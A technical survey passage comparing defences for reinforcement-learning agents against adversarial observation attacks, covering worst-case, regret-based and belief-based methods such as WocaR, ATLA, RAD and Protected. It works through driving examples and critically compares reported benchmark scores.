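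The loss isn't always small. In the experiments of Belaire and colleagues, without an attack, WocaR scored 8% below the undefended agent on Walker2d, 24% below on Hopper and 31% below on HalfCheetah. In the driving tasks, it lost 13% on the highway and nothing when merging.

It is also unclear how much of WocaR's robustness comes from its worst-case estimate. Liang and colleagues found that, on Hopper, WocaR without L_reg still did better than agents trained against learned attackers. But in the large test by Andam and colleagues, the worst-case estimate achieved little on its own on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where WocaR kept almost none of its score until they added the SA penalty. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) also report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the published WocaR code leaves out the state weights, although Liang and colleagues found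 that those weights helped in their experiments.

### Alternating training against a learned attacker

Another way to prepare for the worst case is to train an attacker alongside the agent. If J(π, ν) is the return of policy π under attacker ν, the aim is

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν).

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced a method for this called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). ATLA first freezes the agent and uses PPO to train an attacker to lower the agent's return. It then freezes the attacker, trains the agent on the perturbed observations, and repeats both stages until training ends. Because the attacker plans over whole episodes, the agent can learn to avoid states where a series of perturbations would do great harm. PA-ATLA works the same way but uses PA-AD as the attacker.

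The main drawback is that training needs more experience, because the attacker has to learn again whenever the agent changes. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, put this at twice the usual number of training steps. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues found that ATLA and WocaR took 2.1 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long.

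An agent can also learn a response that works only against the attacker it trained with. Suppose the attacker always overstates the gap to the next car by two metres. The agent can learn to subtract two metres, which corrects the observation. It will then underestimate the gap by two metres when nobody attacks, and by four metres when a new attacker understates it by two metres. Liang and colleagues suspected something similar on Walker2d, where a PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg. Their WocaR agent lowered its body instead, which looks like a more general way to avoid falling.

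Andam and colleagues tested both kinds of agent against Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, with hundreds of versions of each attack. The table gives the lowest score for each type.

| Task and agent | Nominal | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,736 |
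| HalfCheetah, ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |

Robust Sarsa, a myopic attack that neither method includes in training, did the most damage to every agent on Hopper and Walker2d. The PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d kept 65% of its score under PA-AD, the type of attacker it had trained against, but only 28% under Robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah, however, ATLA did worst against SA-RL, the type it had trained against, which suggests that its training attackers were much weaker than the best of the 600 SA-RL attackers in the test. If the training attacker is weak, the agent's score during training overstates its robustness.

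These results may be somewhat unfair to ATLA and PA-ATLA. Andam and colleagues gave every method two million training steps and left out the SA penalty that earlier studies had added to these two methods. They were also promoting a rival method.

### Why maximin agents become too cautious

Several separate causes can make a maximin agent too cautious, and some are easier to remove than others.

The simplest assumption is that an attack is always under way. In the driving table, suppose the car is near with probability p and far otherwise. Going fast earns 10 − 20p on average, keeping speed earns 7 − 5p, and braking earns 3. Going fast is best if p is below 20%, and braking is best only if p is above 80%. An agent following the maximin rule brakes even if p is one in a million.

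Caution also compounds over time, because WocaR takes a minimum at every future step. If each perturbed decision carries a 5% risk of a crash, a car that makes 30 decisions has a 21% chance of avoiding a crash when the attacker perturbs all of them, and an 86% chance when the attacker can perturb only three. An agent trained for the first case may avoid roads that would be reasonable in the second. The 21% figure is correct for an attacker who never stops, so whether the agent is too cautious depends on the attacker it faces.

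CARRL does not compound the minimum, but it ignores earlier observations. Suppose the budget is two metres, the gap can change by at most one metre per second, and the agent sees a gap of 15 metres and then 12 a second later. The first observation means the gap was at least 13 metres, so it must now be at least 12. CARRL uses only the second observation, so it prepares for a gap of 10 metres.

Loose network bounds affect WocaR more than CARRL. CARRL's choice doesn't change if the bounds lower the estimates for all actions equally. In the collision-avoidance task, Everett and colleagues compared their fast bounds with tighter ones that took much longer to compute. The two led to the same action more than 99% of the time for budgets below 0.1, but diverged at larger budgets. In WocaR, loose bounds can put actions on the list that no permitted perturbation would cause, and the resulting errors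 add up. If the minimum is too low by e in every state, the final estimate is too low by γe/(1 − γ), or 99e when γ = 0.99.

Finally, an attacker can be too strong for the agent to learn anything. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. If there is another route, attacks near the bridge teach the agent to use that route. If the bridge is the only way across and the attacker hides everything while the agent is on it, no policy can cross reliably, so the agent never earns the reward it needs to learn from. In a small grid world where the attacker altered movement instead of observations, planning for the worst case produced an agent that completely avoided the path to the goal.

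Too much caution may even weaken guarantees about performance under attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum for an agent's performance under bounded attacks, weighting low returns more heavily than high ones. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised this minimum, particularly against stronger attacks, but too much risk aversion lowered it.

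### Soft attackers and virtual training

One way to reduce caution is to train against a weaker attacker. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from p(z|s), a distribution of the noise that the designer expects, such as ordinary sensor error. The attacker may depart from p but incurs a cost for doing so. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that cost, the best attacker chooses observation z with probability proportional to

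p(z|s) · exp(−Q(s, π(z))/α).

A larger α keeps the attacker closer to ordinary noise. Suppose two observations are equally likely under p, and one leads the car to brake (worth 20) while the other leads it to accelerate (worth 0). The attacker chooses the harmful observation 55% of the time with α = 100, 88% of the time with α = 10, and almost always with α = 1.

For training, the attacker draws several perturbations from p and picks one of them using the exponential weights. The agent's value estimate then uses a soft minimum instead of a strict one:

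−α log E[exp(−Q(s, π(z))/α)],

where the average is over noise drawn from p, and a term that encourages exploration is left out. In the example, the strict minimum is 0 and the plain average is 10. The soft minimum is 9.5 with α = 100, 5.7 with α = 10 and 0.7 with α = 1. A second version of the attacker uses the worst perturbation with a fixed probability and random noise the rest of the time.

Both versions work with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that, like DQN, learns from stored experience. ATLA cannot reuse old experience because its attacker needs episodes played by the current agent. Nakanishi and colleagues report good robustness and efficient use of experience, and prove that the value updates under both attackers converge. But the attacker in training will never use a perturbation that the designer's noise model leaves out entirely.

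Their 2025 paper develops this idea into virtual alternative training (VALT). The attacker gains exactly what the agent loses, so once the agent has learned its own value under attack, the attacker's value follows by changing the sign:

Q_attacker(s, z) = −Σₐ π(a|z) Q(s, a).

Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this relationship holds when the attacker has the kind of soft constraint described above. The program can therefore calculate the attacker's behaviour from the agent's value network and update the agent against it, without training a separate attacker or playing the extra episodes that ATLA needs. They present two algorithms based on SAC and report that both are robust and sample-efficient. However, the calculated attacker is only as good as the agent's value estimates, which are often poor early in training.

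### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

Schott and colleagues limit the attacker by how much reward it destroys. Let Q_nom be the best value that an agent could achieve without an attack and Q_worst the best that it could achieve against the strongest attacker. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q_nom − Q_worst).

For example, if these values are 20 and 0 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a return of at least 12. The attacker has to use a small perturbation on the narrow bridge but can use a large one on open ground, where the agent can easily recover.

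A learned network estimates the return under each attack strength. At every step, the program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that preserves enough reward. It then draws the actual strength at random, with most of the probability below that limit. A gradient attack supplies the direction of the perturbation.

The value of α also affects when the agent learns to prefer a safer action, which is approximately when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss when nobody attacks. In the driving table, keeping speed instead of going fast gains 12 points in the worst case and loses 3 when the observation is true, so the agent would switch for any α below 0.8. If the strongest attacker can destroy all reward everywhere, the worst case is equally bad for every action, and training does not favour safer routes.

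Schott and colleagues took a trained SAC agent for HalfCheetah and trained it further with attacks of this kind. Agents with α between 0.3 and 0.7 held up well over a wide range of attack strengths, and α = 0.6 gave the best result. Agents trained against one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained against randomly chosen strengths coped with a wider range, but the agent with α = 0.6 scored higher at every strength, including with no attack. These results suggest that a limited attacker can improve scores both with and without attacks, but they come from one task with three training runs per setting.

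### Estimating the worst case from ordinary episodes

Adversarial importance sampling, or Advis, keeps the worst-case attacker but makes its effect cheaper to estimate. Andam and colleagues reuse the episodes that PPO has already collected. Output bounds give a worst-case probability for each action, using the same rule as RADIAL-PPO. Each episode then receives the weight

w = Πₜ π_wc(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ),

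where π_wc is the worst-case probability and the product runs over the steps of the episode.

Suppose a one-step task gives a reward of 20 for braking and 0 for accelerating. The agent brakes in nine episodes out of ten, but under attack its probability of braking could fall to 0.7. Each of the nine braking episodes gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, and the accelerating episode gets 0.3/0.1. The weighted average return is 14, which is the expected return of an agent that brakes 70% of the time.

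In long episodes, the weights can become extremely large or small. A ratio of 0.9 at every step reduces a weight to 0.12 after twenty steps and almost to zero after a thousand. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode, estimators with lower variance, and a budget that grows gradually during training. They tried three training goals, none of which was best on every task: raising the worst-case return, making it equal to the ordinary return, and penalising only a drop below the ordinary return.

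They compared Advis with SA, RADIAL, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR, each without an added SA penalty. Against 2,328 learned attackers, Advis had the highest worst-case score on all three tasks. The table compares it with the best of the other five on that measure.

| Task | Advis, nominal / lowest | Best of the others, nominal / lowest |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 / 4,111 | RADIAL: 4,054 / 4,028 |
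| Hopper | 2,600 / 1,569 | SA: 3,555 / 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 / 2,155 | PA-ATLA: 5,781 / 1,624 |

The improvement on HalfCheetah was small. On Hopper and Walker2d, Advis had a lower nominal score than the runner-up. Advis trained faster than the other defences, taking about 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO with similar batch sizes.

These results look less impressive beside the same researchers' work on constrained regularisation, which used the same three tasks, budgets and number of attackers. Several methods there had a higher worst-case score than Advis on HalfCheetah, and two more than doubled its score on Walker2d. Advis beat all of them only on Hopper, by 82 points.

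## Regret objectives, which limit what an attack can take away

The maximin agent in the driving example brakes because it considers only each action's lowest reward. A regret objective instead limits regret, which is the gap between a reference value and the value the agent obtains. Different references lead to very different behaviour.

### Three reference values

Decision theory usually takes the best action in hindsight as the reference. If the true state is s and the agent takes action a, its hindsight regret is

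max over a′ of R(s, a′) − R(s, a).

If the car is near, braking is best and earns 3. Going fast earns −10, a hindsight regret of 13, while keeping speed has a regret of 1. If the car is far, going fast is best, so keeping speed has a regret of 3 and braking has a regret of 7. An agent that minimises its largest hindsight regret keeps its speed.

Belaire and colleagues compare the agent with itself. Their reference is the value that the same policy would earn if nobody attacked it. For an observation z and an attacker ν, this same-policy regret is

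δ(z) = V(z) − V_ν(z).

V(z) is the value if z is the true state, while V_ν(z) is the value if the attacker may have produced z from another state and keeps attacking. Zhang and colleagues' theorem about regularised policies bounds the same quantity, except that it starts from the true state.

In the driving example, the observation shows the car as far away. Going fast would earn 10 if the car were far away but could earn −10, so its largest same-policy regret is 20. Keeping speed would earn 7 but could earn 2, so its largest regret is 5. Braking always earns 3, so its regret is 0 and the agent brakes.

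Same-policy regret can make an agent even more cautious than the maximin rule does. Suppose the car could also stop, for a reward of 1 in every state. A maximin agent would still brake, because 3 is more than 1. But stopping and braking both have a same-policy regret of 0, so an agent that minimises this regret has no reason to prefer braking.

| Action | Lowest reward | Largest hindsight regret | Largest same-policy regret |
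|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | −10 | 13 | 20 |
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Brake | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, measure regret over many episodes. Their agent may change its policy after each episode, and the reference is the single policy that would have earned the most against the same attackers. In its practical form, the comparison covers only a fixed, finite set of policies. If J(π, νₜ) is the return of policy π against the attacker in episode t, and πₜ is the policy the agent used, this fixed-set regret is

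max over π in the set of Σₜ [J(π, νₜ) − J(πₜ, νₜ)].

Suppose each episode consists of one decision from the driving example. The car ahead is far in 70 episodes and near in 30. Always going fast would earn 400 in total, always keeping speed 550, and always braking 300. An agent that earned 500 has a fixed-set regret of 50, measured against the 550 from always keeping speed. The agent can't reduce this regret by performing badly when nobody attacks, because the 550 doesn't depend on its own performance.

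### Why minimax regret is hard to optimise

Belaire and colleagues would ideally find the policy that minimises the largest same-policy regret over all attackers. Searching over attackers is hard because there can be infinitely many, and an agent trained against a few types may not withstand the rest.

More fundamentally, same-policy regret lacks optimal substructure, the property that the best plan from now on includes the best plan from the next step on. DQN relies on this property when it estimates the value of one state from the value of the next. Same-policy regret compares a run under attack with a run without one, and after the first step the two may pass through different states.

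Suppose a car is approaching a junction. Without an attack it continues onto road X, but an attacker can divert it onto road Y, where it earns 4 whatever it does. On road X, driving quickly earns 10 with or without an attack, while driving slowly earns 4 without an attack and 2 with one. For a car already on road X, driving quickly is better and has a regret of 0.

For a car still at the junction, a plan to drive quickly on road X has a largest regret of 10 − 4 = 6, because the attacker can divert the car. A plan to drive slowly has a largest regret of only 2, because its expected reward is lower to begin with. The plan that minimises regret from the junction therefore has the car drive slowly on road X, which is the wrong choice there.

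Policy gradient methods such as PPO face the same difficulty. Belaire and colleagues point out that calculating how regret changes with the policy would require simulating a combinatorial number of perturbed trajectories.

### Cumulative contradictory expected regret

Their substitute, cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER), adds up the reward the agent could lose at each step. It is "contradictory" because the best action for the observed state may contradict the best action for the true one. Its recursion is

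δ_C(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γE[δ_C(z′)],

where a = π(z) and z′ is the next state if z was true and nobody attacks. The first two terms give the largest immediate loss if the agent chooses a and the true state is not z.

CCER has optimal substructure because it follows a single trajectory. The immediate loss depends on the current observation and action, and the next state follows the ordinary transition probabilities. Reducing CCER from the next step on therefore never increases the total. In effect, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with losses in place of rewards, which both DQN and PPO can solve.

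However, CCER ignores the later consequences of a wrong action. In the earlier example of the car behind the lorry, an attacker could make the car drift closer, which lost the agent 0.3 immediately but made a later crash possible. CCER counts only the 0.3. It does count a crash that could happen within the current step, so the agent can plan to avoid positions just short of a collision. Belaire and colleagues do not prove a limit on how far CCER can differ from the regret it replaces.

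### CCER as a mixture of observed and worst reward

Minimising CCER alone can make an agent too cautious, so Belaire and colleagues also use the combination V(z) − βδ_C(z), where β sets the weight on caution. A short calculation, which their paper does not include, shows what this combination maximises. V and δ_C both add up terms along the same unattacked journey. At each step, V contributes R(zₜ, aₜ), and the second term subtracts β times the difference between R(zₜ, aₜ) and the worst reward in the neighbourhood. Collecting the terms gives

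V(z) − βδ_C(z) = E Σₜ γᵗ [(1 − β)R(zₜ, aₜ) + β min over s in N(zₜ) of R(s, aₜ)].

For β between 0 and 1, the agent maximises a weighted average of the reward it would earn if the observation were true and the worst reward it could earn, with weight β on the worst reward. In the driving example, going fast scores 10 − 20β, keeping speed scores 7 − 5β and braking scores 3. The agent goes fast if β is below 0.2, keeps its speed if β is between 0.2 and 0.8, and brakes if β is above 0.8.

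These are also the average rewards if the car is near with probability β and far otherwise. So in a one-step problem, choosing β amounts to guessing how often the worst state is the true one. WocaR's mixture of observed and worst rewards leads to the same choices when its weight κ equals β/(1 − β).

The two methods differ over longer episodes. WocaR estimates the return when attacks change which states the agent reaches. With the CCER combination at β = 1, the agent assumes the worst reward at every step but still expects to reach the states it would reach without an attack.

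If β is above 1, the observed reward has a negative weight. Minimising CCER alone is the extreme case, in which only the gap between the observed and worst rewards matters. An action with a constant payoff has no such gap, so it gets a perfect score. Minimising CCER alone therefore favours braking in the original table and does not penalise stopping.

### The three RAD algorithms

Belaire and colleagues call their approach regret-based adversarial defense (RAD). RAD-DRN, the version based on DQN, trains a network to estimate δ_C(z, a), the CCER of each possible action. For each stored step, training does the following:

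1. It samples ten states from the neighbourhood of z and finds the lowest reward that action a would earn in any of them.
2. It subtracts this from R(z, a) to get the immediate loss.
3. It moves the estimate δ_C(z, a) towards that loss plus γ min δ_C(z′, a′), where the minimum is over the next actions.

The agent then takes the action with the lowest estimate. Belaire and colleagues tried two, five, ten and twenty samples and found ten sufficient. They used a neighbourhood radius of 3/255, and changing it to 2/255 or 5/255 made little difference to final performance. Ten samples may still miss the worst state when an observation has thousands of components, for the same reason that random noise is a weak attack.

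To reduce unnecessary caution, RAD-DRN has a final stage of 500 episodes without an attacker. This stage trains another DQN to maximise V − βδ_C, but the DQN can choose only between the action with the highest ordinary value and the action with the lowest CCER. This restriction can exclude a good compromise. In the driving example, the agent can only go fast or brake. It goes fast if β is below 0.35 and brakes otherwise, even though keeping its speed would maximise V − βδ_C for any β between 0.2 and 0.8.

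RAD-PPO uses a policy gradient instead. It replaces PPO's ordinary advantage with

A_C(z, a) = −[δ_C(z, a) − δ_C(z)],

which is positive when an action has less CCER than the policy's average. Training makes such actions more likely. Neither this formula nor the gradient contains a value term, so RAD-PPO as published minimises CCER alone.

Its scores on the robot tasks are hard to reconcile with that description. CCER alone gives the agent no obvious reason to run, yet RAD-PPO scored 4,426 on HalfCheetah. Belaire and colleagues built the method into WocaR's code for these tasks, and WocaR's training includes the ordinary PPO loss. Their later paper on counterfactual error uses a PPO variant that subtracts a robustness term, with a weight of 0.2, from the ordinary advantage, and they say this weight matches the one in their earlier regret work. The RAD-PPO agents therefore probably learned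 from ordinary reward as well.

RAD-CHT trains an agent against attackers using a structure from cognitive hierarchy theory, an economic model in which each player assumes that the others think fewer steps ahead. At level 0, both the agent and the attacker act at random. At level 1, the agent learns to minimise CCER against the random attacker, while a new attacker learns to minimise the random agent's return. At each higher level, both sides train against a mixture of all the opponents from lower levels.

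The mixture follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is one less than the level. At level 3, for example, the agent weights the attackers from levels 0, 1 and 2 by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. RAD-CHT's version of CCER replaces the worst reward in the neighbourhood with the average reward under these attackers. In the driving example, braking still has a CCER of zero because its reward is the same whatever the attacker does.

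### How the RAD agents scored

Each cell in the table gives the nominal score, the score under the learned attack (MAD for the robots) and the score under PGD. The last column gives the highest score under each attack among CARRL, RADIAL and WocaR, though CARRL was not included in the robot tasks.

| Task | RAD-DRN | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT | Best rival under each attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highway-fast | 24.9 / 22.7 / 18.8 | 21.0 / 20.6 / 20.0 | 21.8 / 21.1 / 21.5 | 6.2 / 15.0 |
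| merge | 14.9 / 13.2 / 11.8 | 13.9 / 13.9 / 11.7 | 14.7 / 14.7 / 13.0 | 12.6 / 12.0 |
| roundabout | 10.4 / 9.3 / 9.2 | 9.2 / 9.0 / 9.1 | 9.8 / 9.1 / 9.5 | 9.8 / 8.8 |
| intersection | 10.0 / 10.0 / 9.7 | 9.9 / 9.7 / 9.6 | 4.5 / 4.5 / 4.7 | 9.5 / 9.6 |
| Pong | 21 / 14 / 14 | 21 / 20.1 / 20.8 | – | 18.7 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.2 / 30.0 / 27.7 | 33.0 / 30.0 / 29.0 | – | 29.0 / 28.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,340 / 1,170 / 1,211 | 1,340 / 1,301 / 1,335 | – | 1,207 / 1,154 |
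| RoadRunner | 42,900 / 29,090 / 27,150 | 42,805 / 33,960 / 33,990 | – | 25,570 / 24,300 |
| Hopper | – | 3,473 / 2,783 / 3,110 | 3,506 / 2,910 / 3,055 | 2,401 / 3,070 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 4,426 / 4,240 / 4,022 | 4,230 / 4,180 / 3,934 | 4,008 / 3,911 |
| Walker2d | – | 4,743 / 3,922 / 4,136 | 4,790 / 4,228 / 4,009 | 3,928 / 3,944 |

RAD-PPO alone beat the best rival in 18 of the 22 tests under attack, although its lead at the intersection under PGD was only 0.01 points. The advantage was largest on the highway, where the learned attack reduced every rival to 6.2 or less but left all three RAD agents above 20.

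However, a slow car that never crashes earns about 20 under the default highway reward. RAD-PPO and RAD-CHT scored between 20.0 and 21.8 with and without attacks, so they may have learned to drive slowly, which CCER alone would favour. RAD-DRN had a higher nominal score, 24.9, and lost more of it under attack. Its reported spread under PGD (±24.6) is too large for the default reward.

Belaire and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that all three RAD methods beat every other robust method in every driving environment. At the roundabout, CARRL scored 9.75 under the learned attack, above the best RAD score of 9.33. The undefended PPO agent scored 9.23 there, so the test barely shows whether any defence was useful. At the intersection, RAD-CHT scored 4.5 without an attack, less than half RAD-DRN's score.

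RAD-DRN's weakest Atari game was Pong, where its score fell from 21 to 14 under both attacks. WocaR scored 18.7 and 20 under the same attacks. Pong gives a reward only when a player wins a point, so at almost every step the immediate loss is zero for all actions and the agent has little to learn from. Belaire and colleagues attribute RAD-PPO's better result to PPO being better than methods like DQN. A value term in RAD-PPO would also explain it, because the ordinary advantage still indicates which actions help to win a point later.

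The Atari comparison also mixes algorithms, since RADIAL and WocaR used DQN agents. Undefended PPO agents withstood the learned attack much better than undefended DQN agents in RoadRunner (18,309 against 1,193) and BankHeist (680 against 0), so part of RAD-PPO's lead may come from PPO itself. RAD-DRN offers a fairer comparison. It clearly outscored both RADIAL and WocaR in RoadRunner, roughly matched the better of the two in Freeway and BankHeist, and scored lower than WocaR in Pong. These attackers could perturb only one step in five.

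On the robots, RAD's advantage was clearest on Hopper under MAD. Most of the differences under PGD were small compared with the spread between runs. The PGD budget is also uncertain, because the paper on regret gives it as 5/255, or about 0.02, while the later paper reports the same RAD scores for a budget of 0.1.

Belaire and colleagues argue that regret should help most against long-horizon attackers, because the agent learns to choose safer trajectories and not just steadier actions. They report that RAD outperformed other defences under the strategically timed and critical point attacks. Its advantage over WocaR almost vanished against PA-AD. In their later paper, RAD and WocaR scored 4,233 and 4,148 on HalfCheetah, 3,864 and 3,895 on Walker2d, 2,403 and 2,387 on Hopper, and 2,756 and 2,779 on Ant under that attack. The small gap fits the weakness of CCER described above, since PA-AD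 can plan attacks that do little immediate harm.

### Protected, which chooses among several policies

Training a single policy fixes its level of caution before anyone knows whether an attacker will appear. Protected, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead trains several policies and, after deployment, learns from the rewards it receives which one to use.

Liu and colleagues first show that an agent cannot learn efficiently if it has to compete with every possible policy. In their example, only one sequence of actions leads to a reward, and the attacker shows the agent the same uninformative picture at every step. With two actions and 20 steps, the agent would have to search among about a million sequences. This attack requires making very different states look the same. They note that the result may not hold when the attacker's budget is small and nearby states have similar rewards and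 transitions.

Protected therefore works with a small set and tries to include only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. None of the three original driving actions is dominated. An action that earned 6, 5 and 1 in the three states would be dominated, because keeping speed earns more in each. Adding a dominated policy would not improve the best score the set can achieve against any attacker.

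Training begins with one policy and adds others one at a time. Each new policy is trained together with an attacker, which looks for attacks where the new policy's return exceeds the best existing policy's by as much as possible. The attacker in ATLA instead tries to minimise the agent's return. If no attack gives a new policy a useful improvement over the existing ones, the set is large enough. Liu and colleagues used five policies in their main tests and report roughly twice the running time of PA-ATLA or WocaR.

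### Learning which policy to use

After deployment, Protected chooses among its policies with EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices in which the agent learns the outcome only of the option it picks. At first, each policy has the same probability. After every episode, EXP3 divides the return by the probability of the policy that earned it and adds the result to that policy's total. For example, a return of 3,000 from a policy with a 20% chance of selection counts as 15,000, which makes up for the episodes in which EXP3 chose something else. The next probabilities are proportional to

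exp(η × total),

where η controls how quickly the algorithm shifts towards successful policies. The neural networks themselves do not change.

For K policies, T episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the guarantee is

average fixed-set regret per episode ≤ 2H√(K log K / T).

The attacker may change from one episode to the next. With five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is about 20% of the largest possible return. With fewer than 33 episodes, the bound exceeds the largest possible return and guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 5% would take about 12,900 episodes.

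To compare the agent with all policies instead of just the five, Liu and colleagues add the set's optimality gap, which is the most that any outside policy could gain over the best one in the set against some attacker. They prove that their search can make this gap as small as desired with a finite set if the search solves each step exactly. But the set may have to be enormous. In one problem with two states and two actions, any set of fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least 1/4. Returns in that problem can be as high as H, which makes the result less damaging than it first appears.

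The guarantee also compares the agent with the best single policy over all T episodes. If attacks come and go, that policy may be a compromise that does worse than switching policies at the right moments. Liu and colleagues tested intermittent attacks on Ant by alternating between PA-AD and no attack, with periods of 100 to 1,000 episodes. The weights shifted after each change, and Protected earned a higher average reward than the two defences they compared it with.

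### Protected's scores and the number of episodes it needs

The table gives each method's nominal score followed by its score under PA-AD. For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues also used EXP3 to choose among the existing ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR agents.

| Task | WocaR | EXP3 with three existing agents | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,579 | 3,624 / 2,627 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
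| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,193 / 3,158 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 6,294 / 4,328 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,617 / 3,246 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Protected had the highest score in every row, with and without an attack. Its lead over the group of existing agents suggests that how it builds its set matters, not only the feedback after deployment. Its leads under attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah are small compared with the spread of its own scores (±723 and ±718). It also scored slightly lower than WocaR on HalfCheetah under SA-RL (5,089 against 5,365).

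Another table in the same paper gives Protected's PA-AD scores as 4,239 on Walker2d and 4,273 on Ant. Both scores and their spreads are identical to those of the best WocaR agents in that table, so they are probably copying errors. If the Walker2d score is correct, Protected's lead on that task is much smaller.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a varied set of policies helps even in the worst case because ordinary maximin training often gets stuck on a poor solution. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the median. On Hopper, the best WocaR agent scored 3,284 under PA-AD, more than the best Protected agent (3,057), although the median WocaR agent scored less. Existing methods can therefore find very robust policies, but not reliably.

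Liu and colleagues' measurements also cast doubt on the claim that random noise severely harms PA-ATLA agents. They tested the trained agents that PA-ATLA's developers had provided. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, noise reduced the score only from 6,289 to 6,215. Belaire and colleagues report a fall from the same nominal score to 3,414 with the same budget.

Protected found its best policy within 800 episodes against fixed attackers. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot wait that long, because it would have to adapt after a catastrophe. They tested Protected with only one episode and with ten. The table again gives nominal scores, then scores under PA-AD, and its last column repeats the scores from Liu and colleagues.

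| Task | One episode | Ten episodes | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,573 / 2,210 | 3,691 / 3,221 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 5,019 / 4,480 | 6,001 / 5,520 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,777 / 2,331 | 5,722 / 4,522 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 4,620 / 3,103 | 4,747 / 4,186 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

With one episode, EXP3 has no rewards to learn from and picks a policy at random. Under PA-AD, Protected then did better than RAD on Walker2d and Ant but worse on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where it scored little more than half as much. After ten episodes, its scores under attack were close to or above those for full adaptation. Liu and colleagues chose the most damaging of 108 attackers for the last column, so those attacks may have been stronger and the comparison is only approximate. Without an attack, adaptation took longer on HalfCheetah and Ant, where scores after ten episodes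 were still about a fifth below those for full adaptation.

The ten-episode results weaken the objection but do not refute it. If one of the five policies crashes whenever an attacker is present, and each policy is initially chosen with roughly equal probability, a car would crash about twice in ten attacked episodes. Liu and colleagues do not discuss such losses. They stress that adaptation needs little computation, which matters for a robot with limited hardware but does not make a crash acceptable.

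Giving the most cautious policy most of the weight at the start would reduce the early crashes. But EXP3 learns about a policy only by using it, so the agent would still have to try the riskier policies occasionally, perhaps during an attack. Belaire and colleagues argue that an agent should instead reassess the danger at every step, using the observation it has just received.

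## Belief-based objectives, which weigh the possible true states

Protected infers whether an attacker is present only from the returns of whole episodes. An agent can respond sooner if it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible true states given its observation. b(s) is the probability that the true state is s.

In the driving example from maximin training, the observation shows the car ahead as far away. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the three possible distances. The last column of the table shows the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its probability.

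| Action | Far (0.2) | Medium (0.3) | Near (0.5) | Lowest reward | Belief-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 10 | 6 | −10 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Keep speed | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Brake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that trusts the observation goes fast, a maximin agent brakes, and an agent that maximises the belief-weighted reward keeps its speed. How good this last choice is depends on how accurate the probabilities are. With a belief of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, going fast would score 8.8 and keeping speed 6.7. The main difficulty for belief-based defences is therefore finding sensible probabilities when the attacker's policy is unknown.

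### How a fixed attacker makes the problem partially observable

If the attacker's policy is fixed, the probability ν(z|s) that it shows the agent z in state s is also fixed, and the agent faces an ordinary partially observable MDP (POMDP). A POMDP does not fit an attacker who adapts to the agent's policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* contrasts the fixed attacker with a fixed opponent in a Markov game, where the agent still sees the true state and so faces an MDP, which is an easier problem.

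The agent can then update its belief by Bayes' rule. After it takes action a and observes z, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = ν(z|s′) Σₛ p(s′|s, a) b(s) / C,

where C is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where the action has led, and the factor ν(z|s′) favours states in which the attacker would have shown z.

Suppose the car ahead is either near or far. A near car stays near for the next second with probability 0.9, and a far car becomes near with probability 0.1. The attacker makes a near car look far 60% of the time and never disguises a far car. If the agent knows that the car was near a second ago and now observes it as far, the probability that it is still near is

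0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.84.

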